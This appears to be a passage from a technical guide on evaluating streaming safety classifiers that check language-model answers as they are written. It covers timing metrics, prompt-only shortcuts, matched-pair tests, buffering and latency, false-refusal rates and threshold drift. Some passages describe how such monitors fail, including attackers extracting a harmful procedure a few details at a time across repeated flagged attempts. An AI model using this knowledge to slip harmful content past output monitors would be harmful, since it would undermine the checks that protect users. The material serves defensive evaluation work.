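*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich, 2018) examined how the score behaved in this competition. Participants received each user's posts in ten chunks, each containing a tenth of the user's history. A user with 500 posts had 50 in the first chunk, so participants could not detect that user by a deadline of 5 posts.

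They calculated that a system which identified every diagnosed user after the first chunk, with no false alarms, would score 10.60% at this deadline. A system that flagged only the 18 diagnosed users with fewer than ten posts per chunk would score almost the same, 10.61%, despite missing the other 34 of the 52 diagnosed users, almost two thirds.

A program that never flags anyone would score 52/401, or 12.97%. Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019), in *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection*, list the best score of each of the eight groups in the competition. At the deadline of 5, seven of those eight scores were worse than 12.97%.

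Burdisso and colleagues also compared classifiers that could decide after every post. These are some of their results.

| Classifier | ERDE, deadline 5 | ERDE, deadline 50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.6% | 10.4% | 14% | 100% |
| SS3, their own classifier | 11.0% | 7.2% | 42% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 11.7% | 7.5% | 41% | 75% |
| Support vector machine | 12.0% | 7.2% | 47% | 69% |

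Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, has the best score at the deadline of 5 and the worst at 50. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 370 of the 401 users, including roughly nine in ten of those without a diagnosis, which is too many false alarms for the system to be usable.

The reason is the penalty for a false alarm. If $\pi$ is the share of positive users and $c_{fp} = \pi$, flagging everyone incurs a penalty of $\pi(1-\pi)$ for false alarms, while flagging no one incurs $\pi$ for misses. The penalty for flagging everyone is always slightly lower, apart from a small addition for delay. In this test, a program that flagged every user at the first post would have scored 11.5%, ahead of logistic regression and the support vector machine. The false-alarm penalty depends on how many diagnosed users the organisers happened to include, not on the harm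 a false alarm does.

Trotzek and colleagues propose repairing the formula by replacing the number of posts with the percentage of the user's posts that the system has read. This treats users with short and long histories alike. A safety classifier's score would then depend on the length of the full answer, because the same amount of text is a larger share of a short answer than of a long one. An application also can't compute the percentage while the language model is still writing, although an evaluator who replays finished answers can.

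Another team from the competition proposed latency-weighted F1, which multiplies F1 by a factor for speed. Its usual form is

$$F_{\text{latency}} = F_1\cdot\left(1-\operatorname{median}_j\left[\frac{2}{1+e^{-p\,(k_j-1)}}-1\right]\right)$$

where $k_j$ is the number of posts the system read before it correctly flagged user $j$. Higher is better. The penalty in square brackets is zero for a flag at the first post and grows more slowly than ERDE's. The evaluator chooses $p$ so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts per user in the dataset. If that median is $m$, then $p = \ln 3/(m-1)$.

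Trotzek and colleagues object that this score also uses the absolute number of posts, so it has the same problem as ERDE when some users have far more posts than others.

Because the penalty depends on the median answer length, a safety classifier is penalized less for the same delay when answers are longer. A flag at step 6 carries a penalty of 18% if the median answer has 16 steps, but less than 2% if it has 160, even though the user has read the same amount of text. The score also ignores the slowest detections because it uses the median delay. If a classifier catches 51 of 100 harmful answers at step 2 and the other 49 on their last step, it gets the same score as one that catches all 100 at step 2.

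### A ranking that depends on the deadline

Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 900 safe answers, and the penalty is 0.1 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss. Classifier A flags every harmful answer at step 2 but has an SFPR of 20%. Classifier B flags every harmful answer at step 6 and has an SFPR of 2%.

A interrupts 180 safe answers, which adds 18 to its penalty. With a deadline of 5, each of its 100 correct flags at step 2 adds 0.047, or 4.7 together. A's total penalty is 22.7, or 0.023 per answer. B interrupts only 18 safe answers, which adds 1.8, but each of its 100 correct flags adds 0.731, so its total is 74.9, or 0.075 per answer.

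| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ERDE, deadline 5 | **0.023** | 0.075 |
| ERDE, deadline 7 | **0.019** | 0.029 |
| ERDE, deadline 8 | 0.018 | **0.014** |
| ERDE, deadline 10 | 0.018 | **0.004** |
| Latency-weighted F1, median answer of 16 steps | 0.51 | **0.75** |

A scores higher than B at a deadline of 5 but lower at a deadline of 10. The ranking changes between 7 and 8, and few evaluators could explain why their application needs a deadline of 7 rather than 8. Even at a deadline of 5, B scores higher if the penalty for a false alarm is more than about 0.42.

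Latency-weighted F1 is clearly higher for B, because A's false alarms reduce its precision to 36%. Two evaluators could therefore publish opposite rankings of the two classifiers, each using an established score that includes time.

None of these scores uses the onset, because in the depression task each user's label, diagnosed or not, is the same from the first post on. If every harmful answer in this test were harmless until step 6, all of A's flags would be premature and all of B's would come exactly at the onset, but A would still score better than B at the deadline of 5.

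An evaluator can adapt ERDE by counting $k$ from the onset, so that a flag at the onset step has $k = 1$, and by setting a separate penalty for premature flags. That penalty might be the same as for a false alarm, or zero if the evaluator is happy to stop a harmful answer before the harm begins.

### When one number is useful

Burdisso and colleagues argue for a single measure because it lets researchers compare systems on how early and how accurate they are at once. A competition has to name a winner, and often no system is both the earliest and the most accurate.

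Automatic tuning also needs a single number to compare settings. In one experiment, Burdisso and colleagues searched for the classifier setting that gave the lowest ERDE at a deadline of 50 on the training data. Such a search requires somebody to decide in advance how many false alarms an earlier detection is worth.

With this setting, a variant of their classifier had a better ERDE at the deadline of 50 than any of the competition's 30 entries, but only the seventh-best F1. When they later tested classifiers post by post, they tuned for F1 instead, because recomputing ERDE for every combination of settings would have taken weeks or months. A safety evaluator who has saved the step scores avoids most of this computation when tuning only the threshold and the decision rule.

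The best case for a single number is an application whose operator knows what each error costs. The expected cost per answer is then

$$C = \pi\,\big(c_m M + c_p P + c_d D\big) + (1-\pi)\,c_f\,\text{SFPR}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of harmful answers in the application's traffic. $M$ is the share of harmful answers that the classifier misses, $P$ is the share that it flags prematurely, and $D$ is the average number of steps of delay per harmful answer, counting missed and prematurely flagged answers as zero. $c_m$ is the cost of a miss, $c_p$ of a premature flag, $c_d$ of one step of delay, and $c_f$ of a false alarm.

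In the earlier test of ten harmful answers, the classifier missed one, flagged two prematurely and four one step late, so $M = 0.1$, $P = 0.2$ and $D = 0.4$. Suppose its SFPR is 5%, a miss has a weight of 1, and each of the other errors has a weight of 0.1.

| Harmful share of traffic | Cost from harmful answers | Cost from false alarms | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.0050 | 0.0066 |
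| 10% | 0.0160 | 0.0045 | 0.0205 |

If 1% of the answers are harmful, false alarms account for three quarters of the total penalty, and the operator should work on reducing them first. If 10% are harmful, misses and delays account for most of the penalty.

Changing the share of harmful answers can also reverse a ranking. When 10% of the answers were harmful, A had a lower cost than B at a deadline of 5. If only 1% of answers in real traffic are harmful, B has the lower cost, at 0.009 against 0.020 for A. Safety test sets typically contain a much larger share of harmful answers than ordinary chatbot traffic, so a cost computed directly from the test set gives false alarms too little weight.

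A combined score is therefore worth publishing if the evaluator does the following.

- State every cost, the deadline if there is one, and the assumed share of harmful answers. Choose them before running the classifiers, since almost any classifier on the best available trade-off can win under some set of costs.
- Publish the components next to the score: the shares of harmful answers that were prompt, premature, late and missed, the delays, and the SFPR. A reader with different costs can then recompute the total.
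- Repeat the calculation over a plausible range of costs and deadlines. Burdisso and colleagues reported ERDE at six deadlines from 5 to 100, which is how the odd result for naive Bayes came to light.

If nobody can say how many interrupted safe answers are worth one timely detection, a weighted score hides the fact that its weights are guesses. The evaluator can instead fix a false-alarm limit and rank the classifiers by how often they detect harm within $k$ steps of its onset. This still gives one number for the ranking, and the operator has to judge only how many interruptions users will tolerate, which sets the limit, and how much harmful text they may see, which sets $k$.

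## Checking that early flags respond to the answer and not the prompt

A classifier can get excellent timing results without using the answer, because it also receives the user's prompt, and in many test sets a harmful prompt nearly always gets a harmful answer. A classifier that flags every answer to a harmful prompt at step 1 therefore catches almost all the harm immediately. This prompt shortcut scores well on Det@1 because premature flags count as successes.

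The SFPR can show that a classifier relies on the request instead of the answer only if the test set includes safe answers to harmful requests. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and every harmless request gets a safe answer. The classifier uses only the request and flags every answer to a harmful one.

| Harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Det@1 | SFPR |
|---|---|---|
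| 95 of 100 | 100% | 5% |
| 50 of 100 | 100% | 33% |
| 7 of 100 | 100% | 48% |

With the first test set, this classifier looks better than most of the real ones. The last row is closer to what Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, found when seven open language models answered about 6,000 requests. At least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe. (Many of those requests were attempts to override the model's instructions, which needn't lead to harmful text.)

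An application can already check requests with a classifier before the answer starts, so a streaming classifier that only repeats this check adds little. Such a classifier also misses harm that follows a harmless request. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

Published timing figures often don't rule out the possibility that the classifier is responding to the prompt. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers it detected were flagged within the first 10% of their tokens. The harm may have started that early, the classifier may have predicted it, or the prompt may have triggered the flag. *PGuard* also reports that scores tend to stay high once they cross the threshold. In the versions that carry a running average from token to token, over 95% of flagged cases had at least 20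 high scores in a row. Steady scores are useful for avoiding isolated spikes, but a classifier that scored only the prompt would produce them too, because the prompt doesn't change.

### One request, two answers

Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one request and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and a matching one that stays safe. The classifier gets a pair right if it flags the harmful answer and lets the safe one through. These results are for their base classifier, trained only on the first corpus, where nearly all harmful answers are harmful from the first token. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

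| Answers flagged | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only (right) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
| Safe only (backwards) | 0 | 0% |

The classifier caught 60% of the harmful answers and had an SFPR of 46%. On matched pairs, the gap between these two rates equals the share of pairs in which it flagged only the harmful answer minus the share in which it flagged only the harmless one. A classifier that judged only the prompt would have a gap of zero at any threshold.

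Lenin and colleagues infer the shortcut from the last row. They argue that a classifier that based its flags on the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards, so one that never does must base them on the request, which the twins share.

This argument also depends on the other rows, because a perfect classifier would never get a pair backwards either. The stronger evidence is how often the two verdicts agree. If the flags on the twins were unrelated, the same detection rate and SFPR would produce about 61 backwards pairs. Something the twins share must therefore determine most of the verdicts. It could be the request, or it could be the vocabulary, because the process that produced the pairs gives both twins similar words.

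The timing suggests that the early flags respond to the request. On the harmful answers, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset of harm. Lenin and colleagues also found that 37.4% of an intermediate version's false alarms on the benchmarks came within the first three tokens. At the first token, this version's average score was 0.59 on safe answers it went on to flag and 0.24 on those it didn't. It had read only one token of the answer, so nearly all of this gap must come from the request. The other 62.6% of the false alarms came later, and words in the answer may have caused some of them.

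The base classifier got some pairs right, so it didn't ignore the answers completely. Its score probably depended a little on the answer and much more on the request. The following peak scores are invented.

| Pair | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Result at a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | both flagged |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | right |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | neither flagged |

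The harmful answer scores higher in every pair, but no single threshold classifies both answers correctly in more than one of the three pairs. An evaluator who only checked which answer scored higher would call this classifier perfect. Evaluators should therefore judge each pair using the threshold and decision rule that the application will use.

### Training against the shortcut

Adding more safe answers to the training data doesn't fix the problem by itself. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matched harmful ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell 17 points. They conclude that the classifier had started to treat whole topics as safe, so it still didn't distinguish between answers on the same topic.

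They then trained on a corrective corpus of matched pairs. In an early version, the two members of each pair came from different language models. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points.

Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to the different generators. If one language model writes the safe answers and another writes the harmful ones, a classifier can learn to rely on writing style instead of the prompt. This shortcut also works on the test if the test pairs have the same difference in style. To check for it, an evaluator can have two language models each write both kinds of answer, then pair the safe and harmful answers in all four combinations of models. Pair accuracy should stay about the same across the combinations if the classifier isn't relying on style.

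In the final corpus, both twins in each pair come from the same generator. The released classifier, which averages the base and corrective models, raised average F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% and cut false alarms from 1,465 to 912. F1 rose most on XSTest-Response (17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (13.0 points), which consist mostly of safe answers to requests that sound harmful. The false-positive rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4% on XSTest-Response and from 14.1% to 4.9% on WildGuardTest. These results are consistent with the classifier relying less on the prompt.

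Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the test pairs came from the same pipeline as the corrective corpus. They fixed the test set before generating any corrective data and kept its requests out of training, but the answers in the two sets may still be constructed in similar ways. They therefore advise reading the pair results alongside the benchmarks.

The benchmarks aren't fully independent either, because the researchers designed the corrective corpus partly around the base classifier's errors on those six benchmarks. They excluded the benchmark answers and screened for near-duplicates, but they still aimed the training at the kinds of mistakes the classifier made on the benchmarks. A new set of pairs from another team would be the best test.

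Lenin and colleagues don't give a pair accuracy for the released classifier. Averaging the weights undoes part of the corrective training, so some of the shortcut probably remains.

### Flags before the marked harm

Other streaming classifiers also flag early, though not necessarily because of the request. *NExT-Guard* introduces a classifier that tracks safety-related features inside an existing model and needs no token labels for training. To test its timing, the researchers sampled 300 answers from several benchmarks, choosing ones where the harmful part is easy to locate. Human annotators marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, and the first marked token counted as the onset. The researchers then plotted how far into the answers each classifier's first flags came.

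NExT-Guard's flags were distributed similarly to the marked onsets. The 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard and the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor from Li and colleagues flagged many more answers near the beginning. This fits the premature flags estimated earlier for streaming Qwen3Guard on response_loc.

However, the plot compares whole distributions, not individual answers. If one answer has its onset at 20% of its length and another at 80%, a classifier that flags the first at 80% and the second at 20% still matches the distribution perfectly, though it gets both wrong. The plot also doesn't compare the classifiers at the same SFPR.

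*NExT-Guard* attributes premature flags to training on token labels, which it says makes classifiers overreact to keywords. A classifier that reacts to the word "poison" in a harmless opening sentence is responding to the answer, but it can produce the same early flags as one that judges the request. Some of the paper's examples rule out the request as the cause, because streaming Qwen3Guard flagged too early even when it received the answer without the request.

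### Forecast or shortcut

An early flag may also be a correct forecast, and Kavumba and colleagues train StreamGuard to make such forecasts. Even a high score at the first token can be justified if the language model usually complies with similar requests.

A forecast should change when the answer turns towards a refusal or a general explanation, while a verdict based on the request stays the same. Safe twins, which are harmless answers to the same prompts, test for this. If a classifier flags the harmful answer early but doesn't flag its safe twin, it must be responding to something in the opening of the answer.

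Comparing twins can't settle every case, though. Twins may begin with the same sentence, and a flag during that sentence stops both. The flag may come from the shortcut, but it could also be a good forecast if nearly every answer with that opening becomes harmful.

To check whether an early flag responds to the answer and not the prompt, the evaluator can cut the answer at the first flag, have the language model continue it many times, and use a separate judge to count the harmful results. The evaluator should also sample complete answers to the same prompt from the beginning. Comparing the share of harmful answers in the two sets shows how much the text before the flag contributed.

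| Harmful share from the start | Harmful share from the flagged prefix | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | the opening justified the forecast |
| 95% | 95% | a correct forecast, but the request was enough |
| 20% | 20% | no justification for the flag |

In the second case, the flag is useful, but a classifier that checks requests could have raised it before the answer started. The shortcut should produce the third case, although a reaction to a keyword could too.

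Twenty continuations are enough to separate clear cases. If 19 are harmful, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 76% to 99%, and if 4 are harmful, it runs from 8% to 42%. Sampling only from flagged answers that became harmful would make the forecasts seem better than they are, so the evaluator should also sample from flagged answers that stayed safe.

The continuations should come from the language model that the application uses. Mishra and colleagues found 509 requests that led at least one of their seven models to write a harmful answer. Only 18 of these requests led all seven models to write one, and 159 led exactly one model to do so. A classifier that sees only the request therefore can't forecast correctly for every model.

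### Four checks and what to look for

An evaluator can run four checks before accepting a claim of early detection. Each check gives different results depending on whether the answer or the prompt triggers the flags.

| Check | Flags respond to the harm | Flags respond to the request | Flags respond to keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-only baseline | detection well above the baseline | detection close to the baseline | detection may be above the baseline |
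| Neutral answer after a harmful request | no flag | flag in the first few steps | no flag |
| Matched pairs | harmful answer only | both or neither | both, if they share the keyword |
| First flag minus onset | near zero for early and late onsets | further below zero as the onset gets later | below zero if the keyword comes first |

The evaluator trains a **request-only baseline**, a classifier that sees only the request and learns to predict the answer's label, and sets it to the same false-alarm limit as the classifier under test. Its output doesn't change during an answer, so its Det@k is the same at every $k$. Any detection by the streaming classifier above this level is probably due to the answer.

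The baseline can be high. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on requests with their full answers, then withheld the answers at test time. Four still had an F1 of 53% to 54%, compared with 65% to 70% with the answers included. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, dropped from 81% to 13%. A classifier trained only on requests might do better than any of these, as the researchers acknowledge, so it makes a stricter baseline.

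Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard flags 96.4% of harmful Safe-RLHF answers at the first chunk, but without this baseline check, readers can't tell how much of that comes from the requests. Their StreamSafe results are more reassuring because that dataset includes safe and harmful answers to similar requests, and SentGuard still catches 90% of the harmful answers within two chunks at an SFPR of 5%. A classifier that used only the request would struggle to do that if such pairs make up much of the test split.

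The evaluator puts the same harmless answer after each harmful request, for example "This answer has three parts and begins with some background." Any flag must then come from the request, alone or in combination with the answer. The answer should be long enough for the decision rule to work.

A simpler version of this test uses an empty answer, but it doesn't work for some classifiers, such as HaloGuard, which only scores tokens in the answer. When Mishra and colleagues gave their fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 no answer and kept its usual threshold, it flagged almost every request, including harmless ones. The flags had little to do with how harmful the request was, so the prompt shortcut doesn't explain them. The evaluator therefore needs to repeat the test with harmless requests and compare their flag rate with the rate for harmful ones.

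A refusal is a poor choice of neutral text. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine versions of safety classifiers from six families and found that refusal phrases widely influence their verdicts, even though a refusal can appear in the same answer as harmful content. A classifier with this weakness could pass the test because the refusal cancels the effect of the request.

The two answers in a matched pair, one harmful and one harmless, should come from the same generator, respond to the same request, and have similar length and vocabulary. The harm should begin well after the first step. The evaluator reports all four outcomes (a flag on only the harmful answer, only the harmless one, both, or neither), because raising the threshold may correct some pairs with two flags but can't help pairs with none.

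Pair accuracy doesn't measure timing, since a pair counts as right even if the flag on the harmful answer comes before the harm begins. A stricter version counts the pair as right only if that flag comes at the onset of harm or within the next $k-1$ steps. The evaluator can publish both figures, and the difference between them shows how many right pairs depend on premature flags. Sampling continuations from the text up to each premature flag can then show which of these flags came when harm was already likely.

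The last check is a histogram of detection delay (the first flagged step minus the step where the harm starts) across harmful answers, with a separate bar for misses. The answers need a wide range of onsets, because if the harm always starts at step 1, the histogram can't show whether the classifier is responding to the prompt or the answer.

A single histogram of delays can still be misleading, so the evaluator should split it by onset. Suppose three harmful answers have onsets at tokens 5, 30 and 80. A classifier that judges the prompt and flags each answer at token 2 has delays of −3, −28 and −78. One that responds to the harm might have delays of 2, 4 and 3. A classifier that needs a few words of the answer to predict harm might have delays of −3, −6 and −5 if the warning signs come just before the harm.

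A few strongly negative delays may come from keywords. To check, the evaluator can keep the answer and replace the request with a harmless one on the same subject. If the early flag disappears, the request was at least part of the cause. If it stays, the opening words of the answer were enough to trigger it. This comparison works only up to the first flag, because the new request could change whether the later text is harmful.

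## Choosing k and the false-alarm limit, and reporting the result

An evaluator can compare classifiers at any $k$ and any false-alarm limit, but the values for a real application should be based on what happens to users. The right $k$ depends on how much harmful text appears on screen before the answer stops, and the right limit depends on how many safe answers the application produces for every harmful one.

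### How much harmful text the user sees

Suppose an application always holds back the latest $b$ steps of an answer. When the classifier flags step $f$, the user has seen everything up to step $f-b$. If the onset is step $o$ and the flag comes at or after it, the number of harmful steps shown is

$$\max(0,\; f - o + 1 - b)$$

With $b = 0$, the application shows text immediately, and the user sees the onset step and every later step up to the flag. With $b = 1$, as in Yu and colleagues' system, a flag at the onset exposes nothing. A premature flag also exposes nothing, and a miss exposes everything from the onset to the end.

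If the operator allows users to see at most $h$ harmful steps, the flag has to come within $b + h$ steps of the onset, so $k = b + h$. If it comes within $b$ steps, users see no harmful text.

In the earlier test of ten harmful answers, holding text back would have had this effect:

| Sentences held back | Answers that show nothing harmful | Harmful sentences shown in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
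| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |

The remaining five harmful sentences all come from the answer the classifier missed, so holding back a third sentence would make users wait longer without blocking any of them.

Det@k also gives an upper bound on exposure, even without onset labels. If the system holds back $b$ steps, an answer flagged by step $k$ can't have shown more than $k-b$ harmful steps, because the harm can't start before step 1. Averaged over the five benchmarks, SentGuard's Det@1 is 80% and its Det@2 90.5%. With one chunk held back, at least 80% of the harmful answers would show nothing harmful, and at least 90.5% would show no more than one harmful chunk, or about ten tokens.

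The formula assumes that the application stops when the classifier raises a flag. In a test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag, or about 13 of SentGuard's chunks (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The evaluator should therefore measure exposure from what arrives on the user's screen, not from the classifier's log.

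### What holding text back costs the user

Holding text back also keeps the tokens written during a check off the screen, but the user may have to wait for them.

Yu and colleagues estimate the wait for an answer of $N$ tokens in $M$ chunks, written at $v$ tokens per second, when each check takes $D$ seconds. The time added to the whole answer is

$$(M-1)\,\max\!\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right) + D$$

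The first term is zero as long as the language model takes longer to write a chunk than the classifier takes to check one. The final $D$ is the time to check the last chunk, which can't overlap with writing because no text follows it. The table uses their averages of 160 tokens, 16 chunks and 36 milliseconds per check. The last column is the time to write the first chunk plus the time to check it.

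| Tokens per second | Tokens written during a check | Added to the whole answer | First text appears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7 | 36 ms | 536 ms |
| 40 | 1.4 | 36 ms | 286 ms |
| 80 | 2.9 | 36 ms | 161 ms |
| 160 | 5.8 | 36 ms | 99 ms |
| 320 | 11.5 | 107 ms | 67 ms |

(For the highest speed, Yu and colleagues report 102.5 milliseconds, slightly less than their formula gives.)

With a slow language model that generates 20 tokens per second, holding back five chunks would leave the screen empty for about 2.5 seconds. After that, most readers wouldn't notice the buffer, since people read around five tokens per second and the text arrives four times as fast.

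The checks become the bottleneck when the language model generates more than about 278 tokens per second, the speed at which ten tokens take 36 milliseconds. Above that speed, the delay grows with the length of the answer. At 320 tokens per second, a 1,600-token answer would finish about 0.8 seconds late.

These figures are calculated from averages, so real delays will vary more. For example, a two-token chunk such as "1." takes 12.5 milliseconds to write at 160 tokens per second, so the check on the previous chunk will still be running.

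Token-level classifiers need the same calculation, and their published speeds can be misleading. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token, but this is the time taken to score one token from each of 64 answers together, divided by 64. Each answer's latest token still takes 23.7 milliseconds to score, so a classifier that scores one token at a time at this pace can keep up with a language model only up to about 42 tokens per second.

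### One harmful sentence or a whole procedure

Some harm is complete as soon as the user has read one sentence. For example, stopping an answer after it has revealed somebody's home address doesn't undo the harm. In such cases $h$ has to be zero, so $k = b$. An application that shows text immediately can then meet the requirement only if the classifier flags the answer before the onset. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can't accept any leakage on the most severe harms to hold back a short buffer.

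A long technical procedure is different because its first step may be of little use alone. Sharma and colleagues graded answers about chemical weapons against a list of the topics that a language model without safety training would cover. In their automated tests, an answer counted as harmful only if it covered at least a quarter of those topics, including two or more harmful ones. Suppose a procedure has twelve essential details, one per chunk. By this standard, the user can see two of them without the answer counting as harmful, so $h = 2$ and, with one chunk held back, $k = 3$.

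That tolerance is easy to abuse. If every attempt leaks two new details, six attempts leak the whole procedure. An operator who sets $h$ above zero should therefore also limit how often one user can trigger a flag. The details differ in value, and the most important one may come first.

An evaluation that leaves out exposure can overstate protection against such procedures. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) graded how harmful each complete answer was, but counted the attack as blocked if their classifier flagged the answer at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed, since by the time of a late flag the user has already seen most of the procedure.

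An application that faces both kinds of harm needs a separate detection rate, with its own $k$, for each. If the two were pooled, good results on long procedures could hide late flags on answers where one sentence was enough to cause harm.

### Deriving the false-alarm limit from traffic

Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers, of which 0.1% are harmful (the true share varies between applications). At SentGuard's average rates, the classifier would catch about 905 of the 1,000 harmful answers within two chunks. It would also stop about 74,000 of the 999,000 safe answers, or about 82 for each harmful answer caught.

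If the operator is willing to stop at most $R$ safe answers for each harmful answer caught, the limit is

$$\alpha = R\cdot\frac{\pi\, d}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the harmful share of traffic and $d$ is the detection rate. With $R = 10$, the limit is 0.9%. With $R = 1$, it is 0.09%. The operator can also start from the user's side, as in the last column.

| SFPR | Safe answers stopped per million | Per harmful answer caught | A user who gets 50 answers a week loses |
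|---|---|---|---|
| 7.41% | 74,000 | 82 | nearly 4 a week |
| 1% | 10,000 | 11 | 1 every 2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1 every 20 weeks |
| 0.05% | 500 | 0.6 | 1 every 40 weeks |

For a general chatbot, a false-alarm rate near 0.1% seems tolerable and 7.41% clearly doesn't. However, the third column is too optimistic, because it assumes that the classifier still catches 905 harmful answers at every limit. In the comparison by Zibakhsh and colleagues, even lowering the limit from 5% to 1% reduced each classifier's detection rate by more than 20 percentage points. After choosing a limit, the operator has to read the detection rate at that limit off the curve and repeat the calculation.

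Most benchmarks are also too small to test such a limit. XSTest has 368 safe answers, so a classifier with a true SFPR of 0.1% would usually flag none of them. Ten flags among 10,000 safe answers would give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, which is precise enough to be useful.

74,000 is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the safe answers in safety benchmarks are mostly about sensitive subjects. If 98% of an application's safe answers are ordinary, with an SFPR of 0.1%, and 2% are about sensitive subjects, with an SFPR of 5%, the overall SFPR is 0.2%, and half of the false alarms fall on the sensitive 2%. A chatbot with a low overall rate can therefore still be nearly useless to a nurse or a chemist.

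Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the thresholds that caught the most attacks while staying within several limits on false refusals. The false-refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It could be at most 5% on WildChat's single questions, and could rise by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, whose harmless requests are meant to sound dangerous.

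### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its classifiers, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Refusals | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype, 2025 | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved method, all four kinds of weapon, 2025 | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved method, chemical weapons only, 2025 | 0.38 points more than without it | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
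| New version of the older design, 2026 | 0.073% | production traffic |
| Successor, 2026 | 0.05% | production queries over one month |

The prototype's developers prioritized resistance to attacks above everything else. The increase of 0.38 percentage points represents only 19 of the 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but doesn't act on it. They compare it with the earlier 0.38%, but the redesign can't account for the whole drop, because Anthropic's newer version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Refusal rates also depend on the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set these so that both the newer version of the older design and an intermediate design would refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

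None of these figures is an SFPR. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would refuse, including any that deserved refusal and any refused because of the user's request, before the answer begins. Since nearly all queries are safe, it is still an approximate upper limit on the false-refusal rate for that month's traffic. The 0.38-point increase is measured per conversation, and a conversation can contain many queries.

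The larger differences are in the harms the classifiers cover and the text they were tested on. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow group of weapons, while SentGuard covers eight categories of harm, from violence to copyright. Anthropic's rate comes from production traffic, which is mostly ordinary, and SentGuard's comes from benchmarks that concentrate on difficult cases. So the gap between 0.05% and 7.41% doesn't mean that SentGuard would raise 150 times as many false alarms on the same text. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions, which a rate averaged over all traffic hides.

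### A second check before stopping

An application can use a sensitive first classifier without interrupting many safe answers if a flag only triggers a second check. In the 2026 system, a classifier that needs little compute reads the language model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores and refuses 0.05% of traffic, about one in 110 of the queries sent to the larger classifier.

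Suppose the same arrangement is applied to the million answers, and the second check clears 99% of the 74,000 safe answers that SentGuard flags and confirms 95% of the 905 harmful ones. The application would then stop 740 safe answers and 860 harmful ones, with an SFPR of 0.07%. The 99% and 95% are invented. The evaluator has to measure the real rates on answers that the first classifier flagged, because those are harder to judge than average.

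If the second check runs for half a second while the language model writes 80 tokens per second, another 40 tokens accumulate. Showing them exposes users to about four more chunks of every harmful answer. Holding them back is usually better, because it makes users wait only half a second, and only in the 7.5% of answers that the first classifier flags.

### When the traffic changes

A threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit on one set of answers can produce too many on another, as Zibakhsh and colleagues found on BeaverTails. After deployment, the language model, the users and the subjects they ask about all change.

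*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies the effect of updating a language model but keeping the classifier that reads its activations. The false-positive rate at the old threshold changed, but the AUC barely did, so checking the AUC missed most of the failures. Measuring the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them, and resetting the threshold on such a set brought the rate back to its target. The study covers classifiers that flag prompts, so the size of the effect on streamed answers is unknown.

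It also warns against resetting thresholds from live traffic. If 0.1% of 20,000 unlabelled answers are harmful, those 20 or so answers will tend to have the highest scores. A false-alarm limit of 0.1% allows about 20 answers above the threshold. The harmful ones could fill all those places, which would make the new threshold too high to catch similar harm. People should read the highest-scoring answers and remove the harmful ones before using the sample for calibration.

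An operator can also monitor the scores for signs of change. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected a change in 694 of 800 tests, with false-alarm rates between 2% and 10% depending on the classifier. It was slowest when Llama Guard received text that mixed languages. Such a monitor can help the operator decide when to test the threshold again, but it doesn't measure the new SFPR.

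**Other languages.** Lenin and colleagues tested their multilingual classifier on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, using one decision rule for all of them. In English it wrongly flagged 4.7% of safe answers and missed 4.6% of harmful ones. In Thai the rates were 10.0% and 12.0%, and in Hindi 12.8% and 22.2%. A separate threshold for Hindi could lower one of its error rates only by raising the other, so lowering both would require a better classifier.

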